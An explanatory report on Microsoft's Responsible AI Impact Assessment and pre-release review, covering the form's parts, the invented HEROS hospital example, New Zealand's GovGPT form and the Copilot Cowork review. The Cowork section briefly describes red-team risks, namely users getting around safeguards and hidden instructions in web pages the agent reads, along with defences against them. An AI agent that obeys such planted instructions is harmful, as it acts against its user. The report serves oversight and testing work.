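# Microsoft's Responsible AI Impact Assessment and its review of AI systems before release

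## What the Impact Assessment is and when Microsoft requires it

The Responsible AI Impact Assessment is a form that Microsoft's product teams fill in for each AI system they build. The team records what the system is for, whom it may affect, how it could do harm and how the team plans to address those harms. Reviewers approve the form before development starts, and the team revisits it at least once a year after that. If a system could seriously affect people's lives, the team must also report it to a central body, the Office of Responsible AI.

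Microsoft (2022) released the form publicly on 21 June 2022, together with a guide to filling it in and version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that make the form compulsory. The company said it wanted to share what it had learned, invite feedback and contribute to a wider discussion about norms for AI. In the preface to the Standard, Microsoft (2022) explains that it wrote the rules because laws had not caught up with AI and product teams needed concrete guidance on what the company's principles meant in practice.

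Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples from the public copies. For instance, the guide still contains an instruction to consult the company's list of restricted uses, but the list is missing. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company has "re-engineered" the Standard since publishing these 2022 texts, so the form that its teams fill in today may differ from the published one.

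### Where the form came from

According to Microsoft's overview of its work on responsible AI, the company set up the Aether Committee, a group of researchers, engineers and policy experts, in 2017 and adopted six AI principles in 2018. The Office of Responsible AI followed, and in the autumn of 2019 the company issued the first Standard to its staff. Microsoft (2021) later described a pilot of that version with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. The teams appreciated the examples of how problems can arise, but they sometimes struggled with how open-ended the rules were and asked for firmer requirements and more templates. By then, the Standard already required an impact assessment. Central review of sensitive cases began even earlier. It had led Microsoft to turn down a deal with a California police department for real-time facial recognition on body-worn and patrol-car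 cameras, a use the company says it ruled out as early as 2018.

A core group of more than 30 people, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers, wrote version 2 in response to those complaints, and they monitored the proposed EU AI Act as they worked. Microsoft listed the academic work behind the text in a December 2022 reference guide. The Impact Assessment draws mainly on value sensitive design, a method for bringing human values into technical design that Batya Friedman and David Hendry set out in a 2019 book. Microsoft took from it the analysis of stakeholders, meaning everyone a system may affect, and their division into direct and indirect. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or are the people it makes predictions about. Indirect stakeholders, whom a team might otherwise overlook, are affected by the system without engaging with it, as a patient's family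 might be when a hospital uses software to plan how long patients stay.

### How version 2 is built

The six principles are divided into 17 Goals, each a short statement of an outcome, labeled with a letter and a number. Each Goal that Microsoft spells out in the document has requirements, which are the steps a team must take, and many come with recommended tools. Some Goals apply to every AI system, and others apply only under stated conditions.

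| Principle | Goals for every AI system | Goals for certain systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 impact assessment; A2 oversight of significant adverse impacts; A3 fit for purpose; A4 data governance and management; A5 human oversight and control | None |
| Transparency | T2 communication to stakeholders | T1 intelligibility, if outputs inform decisions by or about people; T3 disclosure, if people could take the system for a human or its images, audio or video for authentic |
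| Fairness | None | F1 quality of service, if some demographic groups might get worse service that Microsoft can remedy; F2 allocation of resources and opportunities, in fields such as finance, employment and healthcare; F3 stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs, if outputs represent people, cultures or society |
| Reliability and safety | RS1 reliability and safety guidance; RS2 failures and remediations; RS3 ongoing monitoring, feedback and evaluation | None |
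| Privacy and security | None | PS1 and PS2, if the company's privacy standard or security policy applies |
| Inclusiveness | None | I1, if the company's accessibility standards apply |

Nine Goals apply to every system, and five apply only to certain kinds. The last three refer to separate company rules on privacy, security and accessibility. No fairness Goal applies to every system, so a team may conclude that none applies to its product, but it has to explain that conclusion on the form.

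Only one Goal in the Standard, A1, is formally about the Impact Assessment, but under each of the fourteen Goals that Microsoft spells out, the team enters or looks up information on the form. This includes the data the system will need (A4), the demographic groups at risk of worse service (F1), and the ways a predictable failure would hurt people (RS2). By filling in the form, a team works out which other rules it must follow and starts to meet them.

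Version 2 applies to "all AI systems", but the published text does not define "AI system". An outsider therefore cannot tell from it whether, for example, a small ranking model inside an old product needs its own form.

### Before building, and again before each release

Three requirements under Goal A1 fix the timing:

- **A1.1.** The team completes an Impact Assessment early in development, "typically when defining the product vision and requirements", and documents it on the template that the Office of Responsible AI provides.
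- **A1.2.** Before development starts, the team goes through the completed form with the reviewers whom its organisation's compliance process identifies, and secures every approval it needs from them.
- **A1.3.** The team updates and reviews the form at least once a year, whenever it adds new intended uses, and before it moves the system to a new release stage.

The assessment thus serves as a check before anyone builds the system as well as just before launch. At the early check, reviewers approve a plan, since there is usually nothing yet to measure. Later, under other Goals, the team sets Responsible Release Criteria, which are targets for the system's performance, and evaluates the system against them before release. For human oversight (A5), the team must do this evaluation on a near-release version.

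The first version of the form is therefore largely a set of forecasts, and A1.3 exists to make the team correct them. Goal RS3 extends this duty past launch. If monitoring turns up a new use, the team decides whether to support it. If the team decides to support the use, it evaluates the updated system and adds the use to the form. Otherwise, it lists the use as unsupported in the customer documentation.

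Two cases from Microsoft's history offer some support for starting the assessment early. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft concedes that its testing before release had not accounted well enough for the diversity of people's speech, and it brought in a sociolinguist only after the study. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it was retiring features of its Azure Face service that inferred emotional states from faces, partly because experts do not agree on what an emotion is. Goal A3 now requires teams to ask at the outset whether a system's output can represent what they want it to represent. Neither case shows that a form would have caught the problem, since that depends on what the people filling it in know to ask.

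### Five categories of use

The assessment focuses more on a system's uses than on its technology, because the same software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. In the guide, Microsoft (2022) asks teams to list every way someone could use the system, however outlandish, and then sort the list. The guide's running example is HEROS, an invented hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay so that the hospital can allocate beds and schedule nurses.

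An **intended use** is one that the team designs and tests the system for. The team describes it by stating who uses the system, for what and where, such as hospital staff allocating beds to surgery patients in the recovery wing. One feature can support several intended uses, and the team analyses each separately on the form. For example, face recognition can let an employee into an office or personalise a hotel guest's visit.

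An **unsupported use** is a foreseeable use that the team has not designed or evaluated the system for, or that it advises customers to avoid. For example, staff using HEROS might refuse to treat a patient because the system predicts that the wards will be full.

**Misuse** covers attacks and honest mistakes alike. Someone might hack into HEROS to change the nurses' shifts, or might simply operate it wrongly.

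The line between unsupported use and misuse is not sharp. An insurer that cut off a patient's benefits once the stay exceeded the predicted length would be using the system to do harm, yet the team in the guide classifies this as an unsupported use. The classification matters because Goal RS1 requires teams to tell customers about unsupported uses, whereas teams use the form to describe how misuse could hurt each stakeholder.

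A **Restricted Use** is one that the law or Microsoft's own policy limits. The Office of Responsible AI defines these uses and revises the list, so a team has to check the current version whenever it completes or reviews a form. HEROS has no Restricted Uses. The nearest public example is facial recognition. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would limit its facial recognition services to managed customers and partners and to predefined uses, though it did not call these limits Restricted Uses. A Restricted Use is not necessarily prohibited, and the team follows any conditions the Office has attached to it.

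A **Sensitive Use** is a use or misuse that could have grave effects on people, and the team must report it for central review. Allocating beds with HEROS is a Sensitive Use, even though the team built the system to do this. The team checks every use on its list against the Restricted and Sensitive labels, whichever category it has already put the use in. In the guide's example, the team decides that all five uses it listed are Sensitive.

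### What makes a use Sensitive

Microsoft's (2022) template lists three triggers, any one of which is enough. The examples here come from the 2026 report, which has the same three criteria in slightly different words.

- **Consequential impact on legal position or life opportunities.** The system could affect a person's legal status or rights, or their access to credit, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare, or the terms on which they get these things. A system that prioritises access to healthcare services is an example.
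- **Risk of physical or psychological injury.** The system could cause significant injury to an individual, as a safety alert system in a factory might.
- **Threat to human rights.** The system could restrict or infringe a person's human rights, or undermine their ability to exercise them. Computer vision in public spaces, which could limit freedom of assembly, is one such case.

The template's wording is broad. It covers harm that "could" result from misuse as well as use, so a product with a harmless purpose still qualifies if someone could seriously hurt people by abusing it. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other organisations, has a narrower first trigger, which requires a risk that the AI will lead directly to the denial of an important service. An insurance model that raised a customer's premium without refusing cover would probably not meet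 that trigger, but it would meet the template's because the terms of the insurance change.

These broad criteria leave much to judgement. Microsoft notes in the template that AI can affect nearly every internationally recognised human right, and a team that took this literally would report almost everything. The template sets no threshold for a "consequential" impact or a "significant" injury.

### Who fills it in, who signs and when the Office enters

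The product team writes the assessment. Microsoft advises the team to hold at least one session for each of the guide's exercises and to invite members with different expertise, since an engineer working alone is unlikely to think of every stakeholder or harm.

The team names its reviewers on the first page, and they sign at the end. Each gives a role, a name and a date, and confirms that the document benefited from collaborative work across the team. At minimum, the PM (the product or program manager) should verify that the form is complete. Beyond that, Microsoft lets each organisation within the company choose its reviewers. In the public documents, Microsoft does not require any reviewer to come from outside the team, so the independence of the ordinary review depends on compliance processes that it did not publish with them.

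The Office of Responsible AI supplies the template for every assessment and keeps the list of Restricted Uses. It gets involved in a particular case mainly when a team reports a Sensitive Use, which teams should do "as early as possible", according to the guide. The questions that trigger a report are on the assessment form, which is due before development, so the Office should learn of such a system while the design can still change. The team must then follow any extra requirements from the review.

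Version 2 also involves the Office in a few other ways. Teams recheck their systems every year against the definitions of Sensitive and Restricted Uses and tell the Office about any that match. If a Sensitive Use doesn't meet certain of its Responsible Release Criteria, the team consults the Office on how to manage the gap. Any team can also escalate to the Office a problem with meeting the Standard that it has failed to resolve. If a system raises none of these issues, version 2 does not require that the Office see the completed form.

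## How a team fills in the form, with two examples

The published form has five parts: system information, intended uses, adverse impact, data requirements and a summary of impact. Most of it is blank tables, which the team completes in its own words. In its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022), Microsoft works through the harder questions, mostly using HEROS, an invented system that predicts how long hospital patients will stay. In 2024 a New Zealand government agency completed the same form for GovGPT, a real chatbot for the public. The agency's answers are much less detailed than the guide's, and some contradict each other.

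### Describing the system and its uses

In Part 1 the team explains its system to a reader who understands the basics of AI but has never heard of the product. The team describes who will use the system, how they do the job today and what the system would improve. It also gives release dates, features, and the places and languages the system will serve. Microsoft wants languages listed by region, such as "British English", because this helps the team work out which demographic groups to consider later.

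The HEROS team trained its model on records from one hospital, which cover patients' medical histories, the type of surgery, the length of each stay and past staffing. Part 1 ends with the intended uses. Of the five uses the team brainstormed, two are intended: allocating beds and scheduling nurses' shifts.

The team completes Part 2 only for the intended uses, with a separate copy for each. A team building a platform that customers could adapt to almost anything may list just "one or a few examples". This leaves out far more uses of a general-purpose chatbot than of a bed-allocation tool.

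### Finding stakeholders and harms

For each intended use, the team first explains why the system is fit for purpose and what evidence will show this. Microsoft accepts experiments, surveys, conversations with experts and marketing reports as evidence, so a team can answer this question without testing anything.

The team next fills in the stakeholder table, which Microsoft calls one of the most important elements of the assessment. The guide provides ten prompts. Six concern direct stakeholders: end users, people the system evaluates or makes predictions about, those who oversee it, those who own or deploy it, those who build it, and malicious actors. The other four concern indirect stakeholders: communities, associated parties such as family members, bystanders, and regulators and civil society organisations. The team tries to find at least one stakeholder for each prompt, even when the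 prompt seems irrelevant at first.

In the guide's example, one member of the HEROS team suggests that patients are the end users. A colleague objects that end users operate the system, and patients don't. The team agrees and enters nurses and administrative staff together as "Hospital Staff", because both read the predictions and allocate beds.

The team lists patients under the prompt about people the system evaluates and splits them into two groups, which shows differences that a single entry for "patients" would have hidden. Emergency surgery patients have varied injuries and sometimes no medical history on file, so the model may predict their stays less accurately, and the staff looking after them may be under more stress. Scheduled surgery patients arrive in a steady stream, and the model does better with them.

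The team leaves out past patients, reasoning that the hospital anonymised their data and that the finished system cannot affect them. This choice is debatable because Microsoft counts people whose data a system uses as direct stakeholders.

The team then takes one stakeholder at a time and lists benefits before harms. A scheduled surgery patient who knows how long the stay will last can arrange childcare or a house sitter. For the harms, the guide has prompts tied to the Goals in the Responsible AI Standard, and two of them yield entries for this patient:

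- **Human oversight (A5).** If the system allocates beds automatically, without a person's approval, a wrong prediction could compromise the patient's recovery.
- **Intelligibility (T1).** If staff do not understand how to interpret a prediction, they could give the patient a bed for too short a time.

Other prompts raise problems that a team might not expect before launch. For example, under the Goal on monitoring (RS3), the guide says that hospital practices may change over the years and make a model trained on old records less accurate.

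For some Goals, the team also names the people concerned. For Goal A5, these are the hospital administrators and their development team, who oversee HEROS day to day. For each fairness Goal that applies, the team chooses which demographic groups to prioritise and explains how the system might affect them.

### Four ratings and no score

Part 2 ends with four multiple-choice ratings. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), the team marks one option for each.

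| Rating | Options | First option | Last option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness (2.5) | 5 | Basic research supports the AI, but nobody has deployed it at scale for similar uses | The whole system is already in use for every intended use |
| Task complexity (2.6) | 3 | Simple: people easily agree on the right answer, as in checking spelling | Complex: people would struggle to agree on the best answer, as in generating prose from a user's prompts |
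| Role of humans (2.7) | 5 | People troubleshoot when the system sends an alert, but do not otherwise oversee it | The system does not proceed until a person approves |
| Deployment environment (2.8) | 3 | Simple: static, with limited inputs and few surprises, as in a controlled research setting | Complex: open and unpredictable, as on a social media platform |

Microsoft does not rate HEROS in the guide, but the system's two intended uses show why each needs its own ratings. Staff who use a prediction to allocate a bed make the decision themselves, which fits the last option for the role of humans. The other use automates nurses' schedules, so an option with less human control would probably fit it better.

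These ratings give reviewers background. Unlike Canada's government, which scores the answers to its questionnaire, Microsoft does not turn the ratings into a score. No combination of them triggers an extra step on the form, even if a team reports untested technology, a complex task, an unpredictable environment and almost no human oversight.

The form has no scale for the likelihood or severity of a harm, so a remote risk of death and a frequent small nuisance would each take up one row. Microsoft asks whether failures are more likely or worse for marginalised groups, and tells teams to include "serious" impacts in the summary, but each team decides what is serious.

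### Failures, misuse and data

In Part 3 the team considers what could go wrong. It lists unsupported uses, Restricted Uses, known limitations, and predictable failures and misuse. It then checks the system against the three Sensitive Use triggers. Microsoft suggests thinking like a hacker or imagining a very negative news story about the system.

The guide's example for this part is a tool that blocks suspicious websites. With a false positive, users can't reach a legitimate site and its owner loses visitors. A false negative exposes users to malicious content, which could hurt children more than adults. The example also includes a less obvious misuse, in which a website owner learns how to trigger warnings on a competitor's site.

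In Part 4, the team sets out what data the system needs, given its uses, its stakeholders and where it will run, and judges whether existing data sets are good enough. Microsoft's example is a length-of-stay model trained on data from UK hospitals, which a team should retrain on local data before using it in another region. HEROS was trained on data from a single hospital, so it could have a similar problem at a second one.

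### One harm from start to finish

In Part 5, the team gathers all the harms it has found into one table. Each row lists a harm, the Goal that addresses it (if any), and the team's first ideas for mitigating it.

The guide follows one HEROS harm through this process. Patients on low incomes may have a history of short hospital stays because they could not afford longer ones. A model trained on those records may predict short stays for them even when they are severely ill. A hospital that relies on the predictions may give these patients less access to beds.

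The team compares this harm with another set of prompts, which describe what each Goal can mitigate. Two Goals seem to fit, F1 on worse quality of service for some groups and F2 on unequal allocation of resources. The team chooses F2 because the system's purpose is to allocate healthcare resources. It plans to evaluate the data and the system's performance for low-income patients, and to rethink the design if it finds disparities in predicted stays or in who gets resources.

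The choice of Goal affects what the team has to check. If low-income patients leave early for lack of money, a model that predicts short stays for them is accurate, and a team that compared only accuracy between groups might find nothing wrong. Under F2 the team also has to look at who gets the beds.

The plan is preliminary. The team does not say how large a disparity would prompt a redesign. The training data described in the guide do not include patients' incomes, so the team would need another way to identify the group. Numerical targets come later, when the team sets its Responsible Release Criteria.

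After the harms table, the team marks which Goals apply to the system, explains every "No", and passes the form to its reviewers to sign.

### GovGPT: a real form

Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency that supported business research and start-ups, developed GovGPT in 2024 with Microsoft and the Whāriki Māori Business Network. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to answer questions using information from selected government websites, and linked to the pages it drew on. Building the prototype took about 100 person-hours, according to briefings in Callaghan Innovation's *Excerpt from Fortnightly Report to the Minister* (2024).

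The completed form is public because Andrew Lensen asked the government, in *GovGPT Project*, for any privacy, algorithm or AI risk assessment of the chatbot. The agency replied in October 2024 with a letter, *Official Information Act 1982 request for information related to the GovGPT project*, which listed five documents. The form was the only impact assessment among them.

In the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* (2024), the team answered "No" to all three Sensitive Use triggers. At Microsoft, one "Yes" would have sent the system to the Office of Responsible AI. The first trigger includes effects on access to social welfare, yet someone who got a wrong answer from GovGPT might not apply for help. One of its ready-made questions was about the benefits a business owner is entitled to, and its sources included business support pages from Work and Income, the country's welfare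 service.

The team would have a weak defence against such a broad trigger if it argued that GovGPT decided nothing, because people can act on an answer despite a notice. The team planned to tell users in a notice to treat answers as referrals to services, not as advice, and expected them to check the sources. But it also wrote that the public "may choose to act on the outputs".

A later pilot of a different government assistant suggests that the risk was real. In *Lessons unlocked*, Govt.nz reported made-up links and wrong answers given with too much certainty. Some of the language models it tested encouraged harmful actions when testers raised violence and aggression. Like GovGPT, that assistant drew its answers from selected government websites, but it ran on different models, so the results are weak evidence of how often GovGPT went wrong.

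Several of the team's other answers conflict with Microsoft's definitions, with the agency's own briefings or with each other.

| Question | The team's answer | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness | Evidence shows that similar uses are feasible in production | The agency told its minister that GovGPT relied on "bleeding edge" OpenAI functions that were not yet fully public |
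| Task complexity | Moderately complex | Microsoft's example of a complex task is generating prose from a user's prompts, which is how GovGPT works |
| Deployment environment | Simple | The team designed the tool for anyone in New Zealand, in all major languages, and expected malicious users to try to break it |
| Goal T1, intelligibility for decisions | Does not apply, because the outputs are not advice | In Part 2 the team wrote that people would use the outputs to make decisions about themselves, their families and their businesses |
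| Goal T3, disclosure of AI | Applies | In Part 2 the team entered "N/A" and ruled out audio, although it had listed spoken answers as a planned feature in Part 1 |

The summary table lists one harm, biased information in the chatbot's outputs. The team matched it to Goals F1 and F3 and proposed to adjust the chatbot's instructions over time and improve the source websites. In Part 3, the team had also predicted that the chatbot could give incorrect or conflicting answers, and that users could trick it into producing falsehoods that could defame people or organisations. Neither harm appears in the summary, where Microsoft tells teams to gather all the harms they have identified.

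A careful reviewer could have caught these problems. The team named two reviewers on the first page, but the sign-off row and the date of the last update are blank. Readers therefore can't tell whether anyone approved the form before development, which the team scheduled for August 2024, the same month as design and testing.

This one case supports only limited conclusions. The agency withheld the whole stakeholder table to protect its staff's "free and frank" opinions, so the team may have considered many more harms than the public copy shows. An "[INSERT]" where the list of languages should be suggests that the document was a draft. The team was also not a Microsoft product team, and it used the public template, which lacks the company's internal links and examples, so its form is weak evidence of how well Microsoft's own teams do. The form does show that people can reach the last page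 of the template without resolving contradictions, since a static document cannot flag them.

In 2025 Interest.co.nz reported, in *Launched in September last year, the Government's AI chatbot for business, GovGPT*, that visitors to GovGPT's site found a message saying the chatbot was no longer available. The minister responsible said that GovGPT had always been a three-month pilot, and the form supports this, since it gives December 2024 as the retirement date. Budget cuts had looked like the cause because the government was closing Callaghan Innovation at the time. A spokesperson for the agency said that nobody had decided whether to bring GovGPT back.

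### Studies of how people complete such forms

Researchers have rarely tested whether filling in an impact assessment changes what people notice. Johnson and Heidari made an early attempt in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023). In March 2023 they gave 38 university students an 80-minute exercise in which small teams played the parts of machine learning scientists, product managers and user representatives. Each team assessed an imaginary video chatbot that either was general-purpose or interviewed job candidates. Fourteen students used Microsoft's template, and the others used forms from the US or Canadian government.

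The students tended to pick up the concerns covered by their form. After the exercise, five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their top concerns, and nobody who used another form did. One of Microsoft's fairness Goals covers stereotyping. Average concern about generative AI in the Microsoft group rose from 3.86 to 4.29 on a five-point scale. The groups were tiny and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, so these numbers are only suggestive. They do fit the design of Microsoft's guide, which has a separate prompt for each kind of harm.

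The students' complaints about Microsoft's template also help explain the GovGPT form. One student thought a yes-or-no answer was too crude for deciding whether a Goal applied. Another struggled to choose a single option for the role of humans because several could fit the product. Others found the template useful for identifying harms but of little help in deciding what to do about them. However, the students had only the template, and Microsoft puts its mitigation prompts in the guide.

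Another approach is to generate possible harms automatically. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), several of them from Microsoft Research, built *AHA!*, a tool that pairs each stakeholder with each kind of AI error and writes a short scenario for every pair. In one scenario, a hiring system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. The researchers had 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, complete the scenarios with possible consequences.

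Across five applications, including hiring, lending and disease diagnosis, this produced 4,113 possible harms. People and the model together came up with a more varied set than either did alone. Nine responsible AI professionals who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed. They also warned that the tool replaces thinking up harms with reviewing a long list, which could be demanding. They disagreed about whether a team should use it at the start or only to check its own ideas.

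Language models have improved a lot since GPT-3, but a recent experiment still found limits to how much AI helps a team assess impacts. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 participants and compared teams with and without AI help. They found that AI improved the quality of the assessments for a chatbot companion but made little difference for a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients, a task closer to what HEROS does. They suggest that AI may be less useful where a task needs deep expertise. Participants used the AI less when thinking up impacts than later, when grouping ideas and planning mitigations, and they preferred asking it for help to having it interrupt.

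## How systems are reviewed before release

Under version 2 of the Standard, once reviewers have approved the form, a team must set performance targets, test the system against them and address any it misses before release. Sensitive Uses also go through central review. Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and described a rewritten Standard in September 2026. The company publishes how many cases it reviews, but not how many it rejects.

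### Setting the targets

Microsoft lets each team choose the numbers for its Responsible Release Criteria, but version 2 lists what the targets must cover:

- **Fit for purpose (A3).** The team defines the problem that the intended use should solve, then sets targets for performance and for each type of error.
- **Reliability and safety (RS1).** The team sets acceptable error rates and the range of conditions in which the system must meet them. For speech recognition, one such condition is background noise.
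- **Human oversight (A5) and intelligibility (T1).** The team sets targets for how well people can oversee the system and interpret its outputs. The oversight tests must reflect realistic conditions.
- **Fairness (F1 and F2).** For quality of service, the team sets the largest acceptable gap between demographic groups and any minimum that every group should get. For resources such as hospital beds, it sets the largest acceptable difference in the rates at which groups receive them.

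Goal F3, which covers stereotyping and demeaning outputs, requires testing but does not require targets. Microsoft notes that methods for reducing these harms are less advanced than those for the other fairness problems.

The team records the test results and decides how often to repeat the tests after release. Under Goal RS2, it also writes down how long it would need to switch off a feature or roll back the whole system if something unexpected went wrong.

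One worry is that HEROS would give patients on low incomes less access to beds. Under F2, the team might, for example, set a target of at most five percentage points' difference in access between these patients and others. If tests then found a difference of eight points, the team would have to reconsider the training data, the algorithm and other parts of the design, and consult its attorney about the trade-offs. If a gap remained, the team would document any factors that justified it and tell customers about it. F2 does not forbid releasing the system with the gap.

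### What happens when a system misses a target

The consequences depend on which target the system misses.

| Problem | What the team must do | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence does not support an intended use (A3.7) | Stop presenting the use to customers and alert current ones, close the gap, or discontinue the system; then correct the documentation | Nobody specified |
| People cannot oversee the system (A5.7) or interpret its outputs (T1.6) well enough | Write a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it | The reviewers named on the form, and the Office of Responsible AI for a Sensitive Use |
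| Some groups get worse service (F1) or fewer resources (F2) than the targets allow | Reconsider the design, document any justifiable reasons for the remaining gap and publish it for customers | The team's attorney |
| The system fails too often within its stated operating conditions (RS1.8) | Try to fix the failures; if the targets remain out of reach, reassess the intended uses and update the documentation | Nobody specified |
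| A Sensitive Use with extra quality requirements fails its own evaluation (RS3.4) | Document the results and any changes to the targets | The Office of Responsible AI, which decides how to proceed |
| A released system no longer meets a target (RS3.6) | Draw up and carry out a plan to close the gap | The reviewers named on the form, and the Office for a Sensitive Use |

For example, if HEROS predicted how long emergency patients would stay too inaccurately to meet its reliability targets, the team could remove those predictions from the system's intended uses and keep the ones for scheduled surgery patients.

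None of these rules automatically blocks a release, and only RS3.4 gives the decision to the Office. A team that misses a target for human oversight must consult its reviewers about a plan, but version 2 does not explicitly require them to approve it. The reviewers may get another chance to object when the team updates the form for the next release stage, but version 2 explicitly requires their approval only before development.

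Teams also set their own targets, so a team in a hurry could choose easy ones. A single company-wide target would probably not work well, because an error rate that is tolerable in a spelling checker could be dangerous in a hospital. How well the process works therefore depends on whether reviewers challenge weak targets, and the published rules contain no guidance on how to judge whether a target is weak.

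### Central review of Sensitive Uses

Sensitive Use reviews are more hands-on. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the central team includes engineers, lawyers, social scientists and cybersecurity specialists. A Sensitive Uses Panel of experts in human rights, privacy and other fields advises on complex cases. Each review ends with requirements specific to the system, which often go beyond those in the Standard.

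One such system, Smart Impression, drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main risk was that a draft would not match the radiologist's findings. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being filed in a patient's record until a radiologist had reviewed and signed them. More than 100 radiologists first tried the feature on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none.

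These acceptance rates are weak evidence of accuracy, since a busy radiologist might approve a draft with a mistake. The team looked for specific errors, such as a missing anatomical location, but Microsoft's account of the case gives no error rates.

Another review covered Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's chatbot. One risk was that the system could imitate a real person's voice. The product team added a mechanism that blocks speech if it differs too much from the voices users can choose.

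Version 2 relies on teams to report their own Sensitive Uses. The developers of GovGPT answered "No" to all three triggers, which showed how easily a team can conclude that it has nothing to report. For generative AI, Microsoft has since added a check that does not depend on the triggers.

### The check for generative AI

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) describes the generative AI requirements the company drew up in 2023. Before deployment, each team reviews its handling of risks with experts from elsewhere in the company, who can add recommendations and requirements. Teams must also identify high-impact uses for further review, which gives them a second chance to notice a Sensitive Use.

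Teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024. To handle the volume, Microsoft built an internal tool that brings the Standard's requirements into one workflow, and a dashboard that shows which ones teams across the company have completed. It also recruited more employees to help teams prepare for review.

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), an employee now starts a review by answering a few factual questions about a release, and the review system automatically selects the requirements that fit the release's level of risk. Someone with no background in responsible AI can therefore get an initial idea of the risks.

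Factual questions should be harder to get wrong than the ratings on the 2022 form. The GovGPT team rated its task as only moderately complex, but it could hardly have misjudged whether its chatbot generated text. However, one wrong answer could hide a whole set of requirements from a team. Microsoft says it added quality controls to prevent this, but it does not give the questions or say how often teams are routed to the wrong requirements.

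### The 2026 Standard

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new Standard. Version 2 has one set of Goals for all AI systems, while the 2026 Standard has two chapters, one for technology Microsoft develops and one for technology it only deploys.

The Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. It has separate requirements for models, for platform services that customers use to build their own AI, and for finished applications. Each of these types has core requirements that always apply. Scenario requirements apply in particular cases, such as agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, or frontier models, which are the most capable models.

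For example, a chatbot that holds open-ended conversations and remembers its users may fall under the Sensitive Interactions Policy. Its developers must then use techniques that discourage human-like behaviour and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft's blog post about the report, explains that scenario requirements can change as new capabilities and risks appear.

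The new **Deployer Chapter** covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers to the public through its own websites and products. The team checks the developer's documentation and considers how the application could go wrong in its new setting. Where appropriate, it assesses how likely and how serious each risk is, which the 2022 form has no scale for. It also records the remaining risk and why it decided to proceed. Deployments in a restricted category cannot go ahead, whereas version 2 allowed some Restricted Uses under conditions.

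Microsoft does not say whether the new Standard still includes the 2022 form. The company was still using an Impact Assessment process in April 2025, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure that the OECD published. Microsoft's transparency reports of 2024 and 2025 both list impact assessments among its ways of finding risks, alongside threat modelling, red teaming (simulated attacks), customer feedback and external research. The similar list in the 2026 report does not include impact assessments.

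Microsoft may have absorbed the form into its workflow tool or may have shortened the list, but many of the form's questions remain in use. Under the first core requirement for each kind of technology, developers must "know" what they are building, including any capabilities or uses that need further assessment. Teams that deploy other companies' applications still consider intended uses, limitations and possible misuse.

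### How many cases Microsoft reviews

From July 2025 to June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases, or almost 50 a week. About 30% involved agents. Microsoft received more than 450 Sensitive Use cases over the same period, nearly a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has processed since 2019.

More than 30% of those Sensitive Use cases involved agents, AI that operates a computer, or autonomous features in productivity software. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Healthcare and life sciences accounted for almost 21% of the custom systems, and financial services for 10%.

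Microsoft does not report how many of these cases it refused, delayed or changed. The totals indicate the reviewers' workload, but they would be the same if the reviewers had approved every case. A count of refusals could understate the reviewers' influence, because a team might drop or redesign a risky idea after early advice and never receive a formal "no". Figures on how often reviewers required changes would be more informative.

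### Copilot Cowork, from trigger to general availability

The most detailed recent example of a Sensitive Use review involving an agent is the review of Copilot Cowork. Users describe a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out in Microsoft 365, for instance by sending emails or scheduling meetings.

Microsoft says Cowork qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities. Autonomy is not one of the three Sensitive Use triggers, and the company does not say which trigger applied.

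The Sensitive Uses team worked with the company's AI Red Team, which attacks products to find weaknesses. The two teams identified three main risks: manipulation, harmful content and unreliable performance. Manipulation could come from users trying to get around the safeguards or from malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

The product team then designed its own tests of whether Cowork resisted attacks, avoided harmful outputs, kept to its task and based its work on relevant content. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" without giving figures or saying what it compared the results with. It mentions no release criteria in its account, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cowork failed any.

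The team added several safeguards to those already in Microsoft 365:

- Cowork asks for approval before it sends or modifies content, unless the user has already given permission in the original instructions.
- It can use only the data and functions that the user already has access to.
- It flags suspected hidden instructions to the user.
- It refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics.
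- It labels its outputs so that recipients know AI helped to produce them.

The first two safeguards have limits. A user who writes "deal with my inbox" might not realise that Cowork could treat this as permission to send replies. Restricting the agent to the user's own access also offers less protection when that user can open thousands of confidential files.

Microsoft released Cowork through its Frontier program in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. In between, it collected feedback and checked that the safeguards worked in practice. The team also published an application card, which explains Cowork's intended uses and limitations. Microsoft does not say whether the review delayed the launch or which safeguards the team would have added without it.

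### Products that Microsoft withdrew, restricted or changed

Microsoft turned down a facial recognition deal with a California police department after an early central review. This is still its clearest public refusal. Its best-known restrictions date from 2022, when it applied version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard to products it was already selling.

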